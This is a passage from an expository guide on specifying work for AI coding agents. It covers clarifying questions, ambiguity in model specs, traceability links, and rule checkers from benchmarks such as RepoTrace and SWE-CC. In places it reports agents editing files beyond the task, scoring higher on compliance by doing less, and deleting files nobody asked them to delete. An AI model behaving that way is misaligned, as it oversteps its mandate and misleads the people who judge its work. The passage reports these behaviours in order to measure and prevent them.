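The instruction to ask probably explains part of the difference, but the models in the second experiment were also newer. Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks, which averaged 3.8 gaps each, so that an agent had to close every gap to pass. In ordinary work, a wrong guess is often harmless, so their figures overstate the damage.

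An agent can misunderstand even a good answer. In a separate run, Li and colleagues quizzed each agent about what the client wanted. The agents answered incorrectly on 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained during the conversation. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 68 percent when it explained the requirement incorrectly. A team could catch some misunderstandings early by having the agent explain each statement, with an example, before it builds.

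Many gaps in a statement of intent show up only once work is under way. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 some database tasks. It asked questions about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it couldn't. The rate fell least for contradictions, since the conflicting statements are often both in the text. An early review of the document should therefore find conflicts fairly well but omissions much less well.

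Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe a shop owner who asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show that most payments that timed out had in fact gone through, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The owner has never thought about this, so the agent can only learn it from the logs. In 64 tasks of this sort, eight leading models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the user's partial instruction than with the full requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1 to 10.9 percent. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 recorded sessions between real users and agents. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary, and the agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project. An agent should therefore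 check the project before it asks the user, though it won't be able to infer the rest from there.

Questions also take up people's time. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had six models interview simulated users about 341 projects and then write the requirements. When users answered precisely, 45 percent of questions clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18 percent when users were vague and 21 percent when they kept changing their minds. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped after two or three rounds with the precise users but typically went on for 14 or 15 with the vague ones. It wrote the best requirements of the six models even though the smallest share of its questions clarified anything, so a team shouldn't judge an agent by that share. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that irrelevant answers can clutter the agent's context and cancel out the benefit of asking more.

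Agents tend to leave fairly technical questions unclarified, such as what "cancelled" means in the data. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), agents covered the intent and scope of a task most reliably, but Codex covered only about 42 percent of the expected points on the meaning of data and a similar share of those on code structure.

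### Comparing models' answers to find unclear passages

AI laboratories have the same problem with the documents that set out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that bring two values into conflict, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. Answers from 12 models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of these requests. If models trained to follow the same document answer a request very differently, the document may well be unclear about how to handle it.

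Zhang and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models and the specification that OpenAI had published at the time. Three AI models voted on compliance, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models tested. The judges faulted all five answers for 1.1 percent of randomly sampled requests and 5.1 percent of requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found contradictions in the specification. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also restricts dangerous information, so for some requests a model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

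The judges disagreed too. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One request was for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. In another case, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some only refused, yet all five answers passed. Like the lenient checker, the judges accepted different behaviour because the text doesn't specify which is required.

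The method applies to a project document more readily than the numbers do, because Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to provoke conflicts between values, and reserving a drill rarely involves one. A team can give several models line 2 and a concrete case. Suppose a member signs in at 10:00 and clicks every ten minutes. Is she still signed in at 10:40? If the answers differ, the line needs work. The line may still be ambiguous if they agree, because models trained on similar text may share an assumption. For example, they might all read the limit as idle time, which is what many websites use, when the volunteers meant total time.

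### Interpretation rules borrowed from law

Courts also have to apply unclear rules and have developed practices for doing so consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some of these practices help AI models do the same. The researchers asked five openly available models whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

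He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges say a response complies and the rest say it doesn't, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. For five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The first remedy was to give all the judges an instruction on how to interpret the rules. They might be told to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose, or to follow one of ten more specific principles from statutory interpretation. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no such instruction. But no instruction reduced disagreement on every rule, and only a few reduced it on a rule about acting only for humanity's benefit.

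The second remedy was to have a model rewrite a rule until 12 different ways of reading it gave nearly the same verdicts. For a rule about torture and cruelty, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The original required responses to "discourage and oppose" such treatment, whereas the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change, but a neutral response could break the original and satisfy the revision. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the new version requiring less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule matches its maker's intent. A Toolshed developer who asks an agent to make line 2 unambiguous could likewise get clear wording that nobody wanted, such as "30 minutes after sign-in", so the owner has to approve the change.

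Precedent is probably the most useful idea for a small team to borrow from law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that the law becomes more complete as courts settle disputes and later courts build on their decisions. If the volunteers decide that members can see their own phone numbers, someone can record that under line 4 so the next agent doesn't face the same question. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests ranking principles and using the higher ones to interpret the lower ones.

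A team could also adopt a reading rule, such as requiring agents to read limits on their conduct broadly. Toolshed's sixth line, read narrowly, only bars an agent from typing commands into the live database, while a broad reading also bars it from running a test script that connects to the database. None of these studies tested such rules on project documents. Unlike a court, a project team can often ask the person who wrote the line.

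### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it looks like for Toolshed | Cost or weakness |
| :---- | :---- | :---- |
| Examples | A member who clicks every ten minutes is still signed in after an hour | Someone has to think of the telling case |
| Defined terms | "Tool" means one physical item with its own number | The team has to use the word that way everywhere |
| Stated priorities | Privacy comes before convenience | Owners have to rank things before they see the case |
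| Reasons beside rules | Members share the computer at the library counter | Longer text, and room for an agent to argue its way around the rule |
| Independent readings | Three people or models predict the outcome of the same case | Time or model calls; it misses shared assumptions |
| A formal version | A condition that a program can evaluate | Someone has to write it, and the owners may not be able to read it |
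| A duty to ask | The agent stops when two readings lead to different behaviour | Interruptions, and it works only if the agent notices |

Examples and reasons are the place to start, since anyone can write them. The reason about the shared computer suggests that the limit applies to idle time, because the danger is that a member walks away. A cautious agent might still add a limit on total time, but an example would rule that out.

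Priorities specify which source an agent should follow when two conflict, and leaving them out doesn't make the agent neutral. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received documentation and tests that contradicted each other. In the trials where Claude Opus 4.8 clearly followed one of the two, it followed the tests 97.1 percent of the time. This result doesn't settle whether tests should take priority, but a team that hasn't decided may find that its agent consistently favors one source.

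Writing a statement formally requires choosing one reading of it. Let *t* be the current time, *s* the time of sign-in and *c* the time of the last click. The session is valid if *t* − *c* < 30 minutes on the idle reading, and if *t* − *s* < 30 minutes on the total reading. The "<" also means that the session has expired at exactly 30 minutes. A program can evaluate either condition without interpreting prose. But the word "click" still needs a definition (does a page that refreshes itself count?), and a volunteer who can't read the inequality can't notice that it is the wrong one. It is safer to keep the sentence, the formula and an example together, and to ask the volunteers about the example. Some lines, including the one about Toolshed's purpose, have no useful formal version.

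Independent readings work best if people decide on their verdicts before they talk. Tacheny and colleagues propose a method in which reviewers from different disciplines write down their verdicts before the team meets, so that nobody just follows the first speaker. About ten employees of the software company Ni2 have used it, on 19 changes so far. Most team members describe it as positive, but the controlled experiment has not yet been run. A change as small as a button's colour does not warrant such a meeting.

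Requiring agents to ask about ambiguities has the best experimental support, but agents left to their own judgment overlook most gaps. Setting a fixed time for questions before the work starts, and allowing agents to stop later, should help. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, sorts their responses to unclear requests into asking, proceeding on a stated assumption, and showing no awareness of the problem. A stated assumption is often enough for a choice that is easy to reverse, and it places almost no burden on the user. For an action that people can't undo or that outsiders can see, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* calls for explicit approval.

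### Leaving something open on purpose

Some ambiguities serve a purpose and should be kept. He and colleagues note that open wording helps legislators agree on a law and leaves room for circumstances they can't foresee. Tacheny and colleagues similarly allow for a "joint build", in which a software team deliberately leaves parts of the solution open and discusses each choice as the agent proposes it. Wang and Liu consider how far to refine intent before handing over the work an open research question. If the volunteers have never watched anyone use the site, they may have no good basis for choosing between idle and total time.

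This is a good argument for postponing decisions, but a weak one for hiding the fact. The undecided point belongs among the document's open questions, along with what to do in the meantime:

> The volunteers have yet to decide whether the 30-minute limit runs from sign-in or from the last click. Until they do, it should run from the last click, and the rule should stay in one place so that it is easy to change.

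The checker can then record which reading the agent used and test the temporary rule, without treating it as the volunteers' final answer. However, marking the question may force a discussion between two volunteers who accepted the old wording because each could read it their own way.

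## Linking statements to code and tests

Once the volunteers decide when the 30 minutes start, somebody has to find the code that enforces the limit and every test that checks it. A text search will probably do for a small application like Toolshed, but it may not for a system with thousands of requirements, so teams that must find everything, such as makers of aircraft software, keep trace links. A link can be as simple as a requirement's number in a comment above a test, or a row in a spreadsheet.

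### Forward, backward and back to the source

Developers follow links forward, from a statement to code and tests, to find what else has to change when the statement changes. They follow links backward, from code or a test to a statement, to find out why something exists. An agent that finds `SESSION_LIMIT = 1800` in Toolshed's code might mistake the number for a leftover default. A backward link to line 2 lets it see that the number is the volunteers' 30-minute limit in seconds.

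Links can also connect a statement to its origins. Line 2 exists because somebody found a neighbour's account open on the library's computer, and a link could connect the line to the minutes of the meeting where the volunteers discussed it. Researchers call this pre-requirements traceability. Links from the document to code and tests are post-requirements traceability.

Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein introduced the distinction between linking a requirement back to its origins and linking it forward to code in their 1994 analysis of why traceability fails, which drew on studies of more than 100 practitioners. They defined traceability as the ability to follow a requirement through its whole life, from its origins to its use and later revisions. Most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from inadequate links to the origins, so better tools for connecting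 requirements to code would not have fixed them. Gotel and Finkelstein thought a single solution for both kinds of link was unlikely. One obstacle is that a tool can record which code a developer wrote for a requirement, but the requirement may have started as a conversation that left no file to link to.

*A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024) covers 77 articles from three decades and reports that links to a requirement's origin have received much less attention than links to code. Links to origins may be more valuable for teams that use agents, since an agent can often find the relevant code by searching, but not the reasons for it.

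Links also go out of date. Some tools record the version of both ends when a person confirms a link, and mark the link as suspect when either end changes. If the volunteers change line 2 to 60 minutes, its links to the timer and the test become suspect, even though neither file has changed. The mark is meant to stay until someone has looked at both ends. This signal is crude, since even correcting a spelling mistake triggers it, and a developer who faces forty suspect links after a tidy-up may well clear them all without checking them.

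Reports on test coverage often leave out whether the linked tests pass. A Qase blog post on traceability recommends asking six questions about each requirement: whether a test exists, whether it is linked, what its latest result was, whether relevant defects are linked, whether the requirement has changed, and whether anyone has reviewed the coverage since. Its example has 94 requirements, 90 of which have a linked test. A report could present that as 96 percent coverage even if half of the linked tests were failing.

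### Evidence that links are worth having

In *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?*, Mäder and Egyed tested whether links between requirements and code helped 52 people carry out real maintenance tasks on two existing projects. In a later experiment, they had 71 participants work on a scheduling program and a healthcare application. The participants did half the tasks with links and half without, and sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they were on average 24 percent faster and produced 50 percent more correct solutions.

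These effects are large, but a correct sketch shows only that someone has found the right place and understood the change. The comparison also leaves out the work of creating the links and keeping them current. The participants were people, and the gain in speed may not carry over to agents, which can search a whole repository in seconds. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, overviews of the codebase did not get agents to the relevant files any sooner. The gain in correctness is more likely to carry over, because an agent that finds the right file can still misunderstand why the code is there.

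In a separate study, Mäder and Patrick Rempel examined 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects and measured how completely each project's links supported four development activities. For three of the four, more complete links were associated with a lower defect rate. The study was observational, so the lower rate may instead reflect careful teams that both keep better links and write better code.

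A complete set of links can still contain errors. Rempel and Mäder (2016) point out in *A quality model for the systematic assessment of requirements traceability* that people make mistakes when they create and maintain links, so projects base important decisions on links of doubtful quality.

### Recovering missing links

Many projects have few links or none, and researchers have long tried to recover them automatically. The older methods compare words. A program turns the statement and each file into lists of word weights, *a* and *b*, in which rare words count for more than common ones, and calculates

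similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²).

The similarity score is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The program then proposes a link for every pair that scores above a threshold. This works badly when the statements and the code use different words for the same thing. "Sessions expire after 30 minutes" shares one word with the code that implements it, `SESSION_LIMIT = 1800`, but two with an unrelated notice that the library closes for 30 minutes at noon.

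A language model can work out that 1,800 seconds is 30 minutes. Asking it about every combination of statement and file would take a lot of computation, so newer methods usually work in two steps. They first use numerical representations of the text to retrieve the files that seem closest in meaning to the statement, then ask the model which of those files belong to it. The model doesn't check any file that the first step misses.

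Researchers judge such methods by precision, the share of proposed links that are right, and recall, the share of real links that the method finds. Suppose Toolshed has six statements and 40 files, which makes 240 possible pairs, and ten of those pairs are real links. A tool proposes 12 links, of which eight are right:

- Precision is 8 / 12 = 67 percent.
- Recall is 8 / 10 = 80 percent.
- The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 8 / (12 + 10) = 73 percent.

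Accuracy would not be a useful measure here, because a tool that proposed no links would still classify 230 of the 240 pairs correctly, or 96 percent.

False links are easier to fix than missing ones. A person can remove the four false links in a few minutes. Suppose, though, that one of the two missing links should connect line 4, on phone numbers, to a page that exports the membership list. Nobody would then check that page, and the report on line 4 would still look complete. A team that wants to check its software should therefore usually favour recall and have a person remove the false links. If the links go straight into an agent's prompt, precision matters more, because a false link can send the agent into the wrong file.

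Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested three language models on links between documentation and code in two open-source projects. The best model reached F1 scores of 79.4 and 80.4 percent, well above those of the word-based methods. Many of its false links came from assumptions based on names. Documentation for programmers often names the functions it describes, so links from a plain statement of intent are probably harder to find. The same year, Fuchß, Hey and colleagues published LiSSA, a two-step method that beat earlier methods at linking requirements to code. They concluded that it needed improvement before teams could rely on it. Current models are much stronger than the ones in either study.

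Even perfect recall would not show that the code is right. If an agent had wrongly set the session limit to 3,600 seconds, a good recovery method would still link the file to line 2, because the file would still be about sessions.

### Keeping earlier requirements in view

An agent that receives requirements one at a time can break an earlier one while building the latest. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a running record of requirements and code prevents this. It uses EvoCode-Bench, which has 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. Each round adds a requirement to the same codebase, and the agent passes the round only if every test succeeds, including the tests for earlier requirements that still apply.

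They first analysed failed rounds from 12 models. Of 3,865 source-file changes, 2,132 (55 percent) were in files that the human reference solution for that round did not change. Some of those changes may have been legitimate, since the reference is only one possible solution. Agents also missed files that needed changes. In one task, an agent had to attach supporting evidence to each anomaly it reported. It added a field for the evidence to the output but did not change the code that collects the values, so the field stayed empty.

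RepoTrace, the system that Liu and colleagues built, adds three steps before the agent starts each round:

1. It maps the source files and the references between them, and ranks the files by how much other code depends on them.
2. A language model reads the new requirement together with this map, the changes since the last round and the records of earlier requirements. It lists the files and functions that probably need to change, the behaviour that must hold afterwards, and the earlier components at risk.
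3. RepoTrace puts a selection of this into the agent's prompt, with instructions to build and test the result, and stores the record for later rounds.

The baseline was the same agent and model without the added text. Terminus-2 is a reference agent for use in experiments.

| Agent | Model | Rounds passed, baseline | With RepoTrace |
| :---- | :---- | ----: | ----: |
| Terminus-2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.1% | 36.4% |
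| Terminus-2 | GLM-5.2 | 16.2% | 36.2% |
| Terminus-2 | MiniMax-M3 | 23.4% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-2 | Qwen3.7-Max | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.7% | 54.9% |

The benefit of RepoTrace depends heavily on the model. Switching agents helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than adding RepoTrace did. RepoTrace also cut the amount of text that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to read in Terminus-2 by 28 percent, but doubled it for MiniMax-M3.

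The effect on earlier requirements was striking. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus-2, the average pass rate on tests from earlier rounds rose from 57.1 to 89.5 percent. Without RepoTrace it had fallen to 14.6 percent by round 11, while with RepoTrace it never dropped below 80. (The abstract reports 56.78 percent fewer regression errors, but that number is the relative increase in the pass rate. The failure rate fell by about three quarters.)

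It is less clear that the links caused the improvement. In one task, JobForge, the agent builds a command-line tool, adding a `schedule` command in round 6 and a `critical` command in round 7. Without RepoTrace, the agent disconnected `schedule` from its function when it added `critical`. With RepoTrace, it kept both working. But the map for round 7 contained 13 files and no references between them, and the list of components at risk was empty. The agent did receive the text of the round 6 requirement, the names of its two files, the likely targets for the new command, and a reminder to keep all earlier behaviour working.

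Liu and colleagues did not test these components separately. A plain list of earlier requirements, with an instruction to run their tests, might have much of the same effect, and a team could try that first. The records also need careful reading because RepoTrace stores each one before the agent starts work and later lists it under a heading for requirements "already implemented", even if the agent failed that round.

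### From 30 days to 90

In RepoTrace's experiments, the tests matched the current requirements because the benchmark's makers had written them that way. In ordinary work, a requirement can change while its tests stay the same. *Spec-Driven Development* (Eisele, 2026) describes a case from work with IBM's coding assistant, Bob. Eisele changed the shopping-cart policy in an online shop's design from 30 days to 90, but the code still used 30. The old tests passed, and every requirement number was still connected.

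For example, the policy might set how long the shop keeps an abandoned cart, and the linked test might check that a cart left untouched for 31 days has been deleted.

| Age of the cart | Under the old policy | Under the new policy | What the old code does |
| :---- | :---- | :---- | :---- |
| 29 days | Kept | Kept | Keeps it |
| 31 days | Deleted | Kept | Deletes it |
| 91 days | Deleted | Deleted | Deletes it |

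The code deletes the cart on day 31 and the test passes, although the customer should have had another 59 days. If an agent corrects the code, the test will fail because it still checks for the old policy. An agent that follows tests over documents, as Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always did in the experiment on conflicting specifications, could then mistake the correction for a bug and undo it.

The link still pointed to the test for the cart policy, so anyone who followed it would have found the right place to make the change. But a link does not check whether the numbers at its two ends agree. A suspect mark would have flagged the test as soon as the design changed, though a person or a model would still have had to read the test to see that day 31 no longer fits. A useful new test would check a cart after 60 days, when the two policies give different results.

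Another remedy is to store the number once, in a settings file that both the code and the test read. Changing the setting to 90 then updates both. But if somebody types 900 by mistake, the test also uses 900 and still passes, so at least one test should have the approved number written directly in it.

In *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, Eisele goes further and proposes moving lasting facts out of prose into tests, database constraints and access policies wherever possible. A team can ignore an old paragraph for years but has to deal with a failing check. Moving the facts also leaves fewer links to maintain. But it would not have prevented the cart problem, because the 30 days were already in a test that nobody had updated.

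More rigorous checks also depend on links. In the same podcast episode as the cart example, Eisele uses a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events in a formal description of a system. It finds a sequence in which two callers can reserve the last item in stock, which could also happen with Toolshed's last drill. But the model checker examines the description, not the Java program, so tests and a reviewer still have to establish that the two match.

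### A trace is not a justification

Suppose the shop's developers repair both the code and the test. The links now show which decision led to which change, but not whether anyone had good grounds for releasing it. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) separates three questions and argues that only the last can be answered "no": where something came from (provenance), how things are related (traceability), and whether the evidence available at the time justified the next step (justifiability).

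Azarang is concerned with the release of AI systems and starts from a real case. A release process approved a new version on the strength of 14 evidence records, and in every one of them the field that should have identified the tested version was empty. The evidence existed, but nobody could have shown from those records that it belonged to the version going live. Azarang proposes four conditions for a justifiable release:

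- The package that goes live is the one that the team tested.
- The model, instructions, tools and settings are also the ones that it tested.
- The evidence comes from this configuration and not from an earlier one.
- Someone entitled to approve this release has done so, in the right order relative to the evidence.

Few teams could check the second condition from the records their tools produce by default. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 delivery platforms and found none that automatically records a digital fingerprint of the whole configuration.

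Some definitions of traceability already include reasons. Gotel and Finkelstein wanted links to a requirement's origins, and Azarang quotes a technical report that defines traceability partly by whether each element "establishes its reason for existing". A link from Toolshed's line 2 to the volunteers' minutes gives a reviewer something to judge, but the reviewer still has to judge it. Azarang accepts these broad definitions but objects that existing tools don't turn them into a decision to refuse a release. That seems right, and it applies to most links between requirements and tests, which record a relationship but not whether it is good enough.

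Azarang's own conditions are also narrower than the word "justifiable" suggests. The condition on approval covers who approved what and when, and Azarang says explicitly that it does not cover whether the approver thought about the decision. Even the unrepaired shopping cart could meet all four conditions. The team runs the old tests on the exact version it is about to release, an authorised person sees the passing results and approves, and the shop goes on deleting carts two months early. This can happen because the conditions tie the evidence to the software but not to the current wording of the policy. A team could close this gap by recording which version of the requirement a person last reviewed the test against, and counting a passing result only for that version. The people who run the shop would still have to decide whether 90 days is a sensible policy.

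### Links for Toolshed

The links for Toolshed's six lines fit in a small table, which a team could keep next to the document. Line 5 itself links reservations to a folder. Line 6 has no counterpart in the application's code, and the row for line 4 needs rechecking whenever someone adds a page. "Not recorded" means that the link to a line's origin is missing, and the volunteers should fill it in while they still remember the reasons for the line.

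| Statement | Origin | Code | Test or other evidence |
| :---- | :---- | :---- | :---- |
| 1. Members reserve tools without phoning | Not recorded | The application as a whole | The number of calls volunteers still get |
| 2. Sessions expire after 30 minutes (for now, from the last click) | An account left open at the library counter | `src/auth/timer.py` | A member idle for 31 minutes has to sign in again; one who clicks every ten minutes for an hour does not |
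| 3. No double reservations | Not recorded | `src/bookings` | Two members request the last drill at the same moment, and one gets it |
| 4. Only volunteers see phone numbers | Not recorded | Profile page, membership list, export page | One test for each page |
| 5. Reservation code is in `src/bookings` | The code itself | `src/bookings` | A look at the folder |
| 6. No commands on the live database | Not recorded | None in the application | The agent's trajectory |

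## Turning statements into checks

A trace link shows a checker where to look, but not what would count as a violation. Toolshed's sixth line leads to the agent's trajectory, but somebody still has to decide which of perhaps several hundred commands in it touched the live database. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) made such decisions for 12 open-source projects, whose contribution rules tell outside developers how to write, test and submit changes. They turned the rules into small programs, which they ran on agents' work. The resulting benchmark is SWE-CC.

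### A commit rule in five steps

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, wants the first line of every commit message to have 71 characters or fewer. That line is the summary that people see when they scroll through a project's history. The rule went through five steps:

1. Extract single obligations. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, read the contributor pages and copied out each obligation with its source sentence. It split sentences that contained several obligations, but the commit rule has only one.
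2. Separate the condition from the required behaviour. The condition is that the agent creates a commit. The required behaviour is that the summary line has at most 71 characters.
3. Drop what nobody can inspect. A rule stays if the agent's work leaves evidence that a program can open, if someone can write down what failure looks like, and if the project requires the behaviour instead of recommending it. The commit message is on record, 72 characters is a failure, and SymPy's guide allows no exceptions.
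4. Write the checker and test it on three cases. The program collects all the agent's commits and counts the characters in each first line. A line of 41 characters should pass and one of 93 should fail. If the agent made no commit, the answer should be "not applicable", because an agent shouldn't get credit for a rule that never came up.
5. Have people review a sample. For this rule, a reviewer would ask whether the program looks at every commit, counts only the first line and uses the right number.

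The three cases would not reveal the easy mistake of requiring *fewer than* 71 characters, which is how a diagram in the paper abbreviates the rule. A checker with this mistake would handle all three correctly but wrongly reject a line of exactly 71. When a rule contains a number, a case on each side of the limit is worth adding.

Django, a toolkit for building websites, has almost the same rule, with a limit of 72. That rule got no checker because the text around it lets contributors deviate from it. Anyone who extracts sentences without reading the surrounding section will miss this. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that stores four parts for each rule: the behaviour, the files it governs, the condition and any exception. Toolshed's fourth line needs an exception if members may see their own phone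 numbers. Without it, the checker would flag every profile page.

Two software engineers, neither of whom had written any of the 823 checkers, independently reviewed 150 of them and agreed on 94 percent of their verdicts. They accepted 87.2 percent of the checkers, weighted by project size. Most of their disagreements were about conditions that covered more cases than the rule did. A checker with that fault records violations by agents when the rule didn't apply. The team did not correct or remove any checkers after the review, so about one in eight checkers in SWE-CC may not match its rule.

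Most of the checkers are also approximations. Truong and colleagues count 294 that decide their rule exactly and 529 that look for a visible sign of what the rule requires. For instance, Django commit summaries should be in the past tense, and the checker accepts a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. It therefore wrongly accepts "Speed up the query." Still, the checker disagreed with a human reader on only 14 of 3,661 real commits by agents.

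### What falls out of the document

The coverage of a set of checkers is the share of statements that have a checker. SWE-CC's coverage is 47 percent (823 of 1,759 statements).

| Stage | Rules | Share of those extracted |
| :---- | ----: | ----: |
| Extracted from the documentation | 1,759 | 100% |
| Left after dropping rules nobody could score | 989 | 56% |
| Mandatory, and so given a checker | 823 | 47% |
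| Applied at least once in the experiments | 519 | 30% |

Of the 936 rules that fell out, 166 were recommendations. The other 770 fell out for one of four reasons:

- The agent's work leaves no evidence, as with rules about discussions between reviewers or the look of a finished documentation page.
- The standard is subjective. Truong and colleagues have a handy test for this: if nobody can describe failure without a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate", the rule has no written standard.
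- Another rule already covers the same point.
- The rule applies only in circumstances that the record doesn't reveal, such as when the contributor is new to the project.

Dropping duplicates does no harm, but the subjective rules and recommendations that were dropped probably matter more to maintainers than many of the rules that were kept. A maintainer would surely prefer a clear explanation in 80 characters to a useless one in 60, but only the length has a checker. The 47 percent also excludes the projects' reasons, because Claude was told to skip rationale and history when it extracted the rules. Toolshed's first line would have been left out for the same reason, even though the other five lines exist to serve it.

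Important statements can be checked too. Toolshed's ban on commands in the live database, for example, is easy to check and may be the most important line in the document. Still, a team that reports the percentage of statements with a checker should also list those without one, so that somebody reviews them by hand.

### What the checkers found

Truong and colleagues gave agents 500 real bug reports from the 12 projects and asked for a complete contribution, including commits and a description of the change. They ran each of four models in two agent programs, first with only the address of the rules and an instruction to look at them, then with all the extracted rules in one local file, for a total of 8,000 runs.

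When the agents had to find the rules themselves, they violated 43.1 percent of those that applied, although they fixed between 75 and 94 percent of the bugs, depending on the model and program. They tried to open a rule page in only 28.9 percent of runs and got any text from a page in 12.6 percent. With the single file, compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, to about 66 percent. The file helped more with rules on commits, where compliance in one of the agent programs rose from 63 to 90 percent, than with rules on disclosing the use of AI, where it rose from 21 to 31 percent in the same program. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the file listed the rules already split up the way the checkers split them, and ordinary project prose could well help less.

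In runs that fixed the bug, 50.3 percent of the violations were visible only in the trajectory. For example, an agent that commits without first running the tests leaves the same files as one that ran them. Only 73 of the 823 checkers need the trajectory, so a few rules that apply to nearly every task probably account for much of the trajectory-only violations.

An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. In an example from the paper, a one-line commit without a description triggers six rules and passes all of them, for a score of 100 percent. A submission with a full description and release notes triggers 24 rules and passes 23, for a score of 96 percent. Truong and colleagues therefore report how many rules each agent triggered alongside how many it followed. They leave out rules that applied but that the checker could not decide, which was common for some subjects. For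 rules on code quality, the checkers could decide only 27 percent of the cases where a rule applied, mostly because the saved record did not include a full test run.

### Tests, programs, models and people

SWE-CC relies on fixed programs, which read files and records and apply the same instructions every time. The alternatives are tests that run the software, language models that act as judges, and people.

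| Checker | Good for | Typical mistakes | Same verdict every time? |
| :---- | :---- | :---- | :---- |
| Tests | What the software does under set conditions | Missing whatever nobody thought to test; rejecting an unexpected but valid solution | Usually |
| Fixed programs | Form, file changes, commands in a trajectory | Applying a rule where it doesn't belong | Yes |
| Model judges | Comparing code or text with a written criterion | Inventing requirements; overlooking faults | No |
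| People | Purpose, quality, whether the document itself is right | Inattention; disagreement with each other | No |

Passing tests is a weak sign that people will accept a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the share refused may be lower today. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests can fail a different solution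 that works just as well.

Fixed programs take little computing time once they are written. SWE-CC audits a whole run on a laptop in about a fifth of a second or less. But agents are not yet good at writing such programs for larger tasks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked them to write a program for each task that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. Programs by GPT-6-astra, the best model overall, rejected 95 percent of invalid solutions and accepted 67 percent of valid ones.

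Most wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In one banking task, the agent left a harmless query that the instructions allowed off its list of permitted operations, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions. SWE-CC's acceptance rate of 87 percent looks much better, but each of its checkers covers a single obligation of about 12 words, and the reviewers mostly judged the checkers by reading the code and trying a few cases. Splitting the document into small statements first is probably a large part of why the procedure works.

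People make similar mistakes when they write checkers. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the existing checkers had defects, and in 35 of these the checker counted skipped tests as passed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in one benchmark's checkers, 24 of which made the checkers reject correct work. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer. The models were right, because the reference used a scale factor that was not in the specification. If several agents fail a check in exactly the same way, it makes sense to examine the check first.

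Truong and colleagues decided against using a model as the judge, because the same run could get a different score the second time and one model's compliance would depend on another model's judgement. They still relied on model judgement to create the checks, since Claude extracted the rules and wrote the checkers, but this happened once, in a form that people can read and dispute, rather than for every run. A team can also combine programs with a model judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses programs for seven kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting files nobody asked the agent to delete, and a model for the four that require interpreting a log.

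### How often models misjudge code

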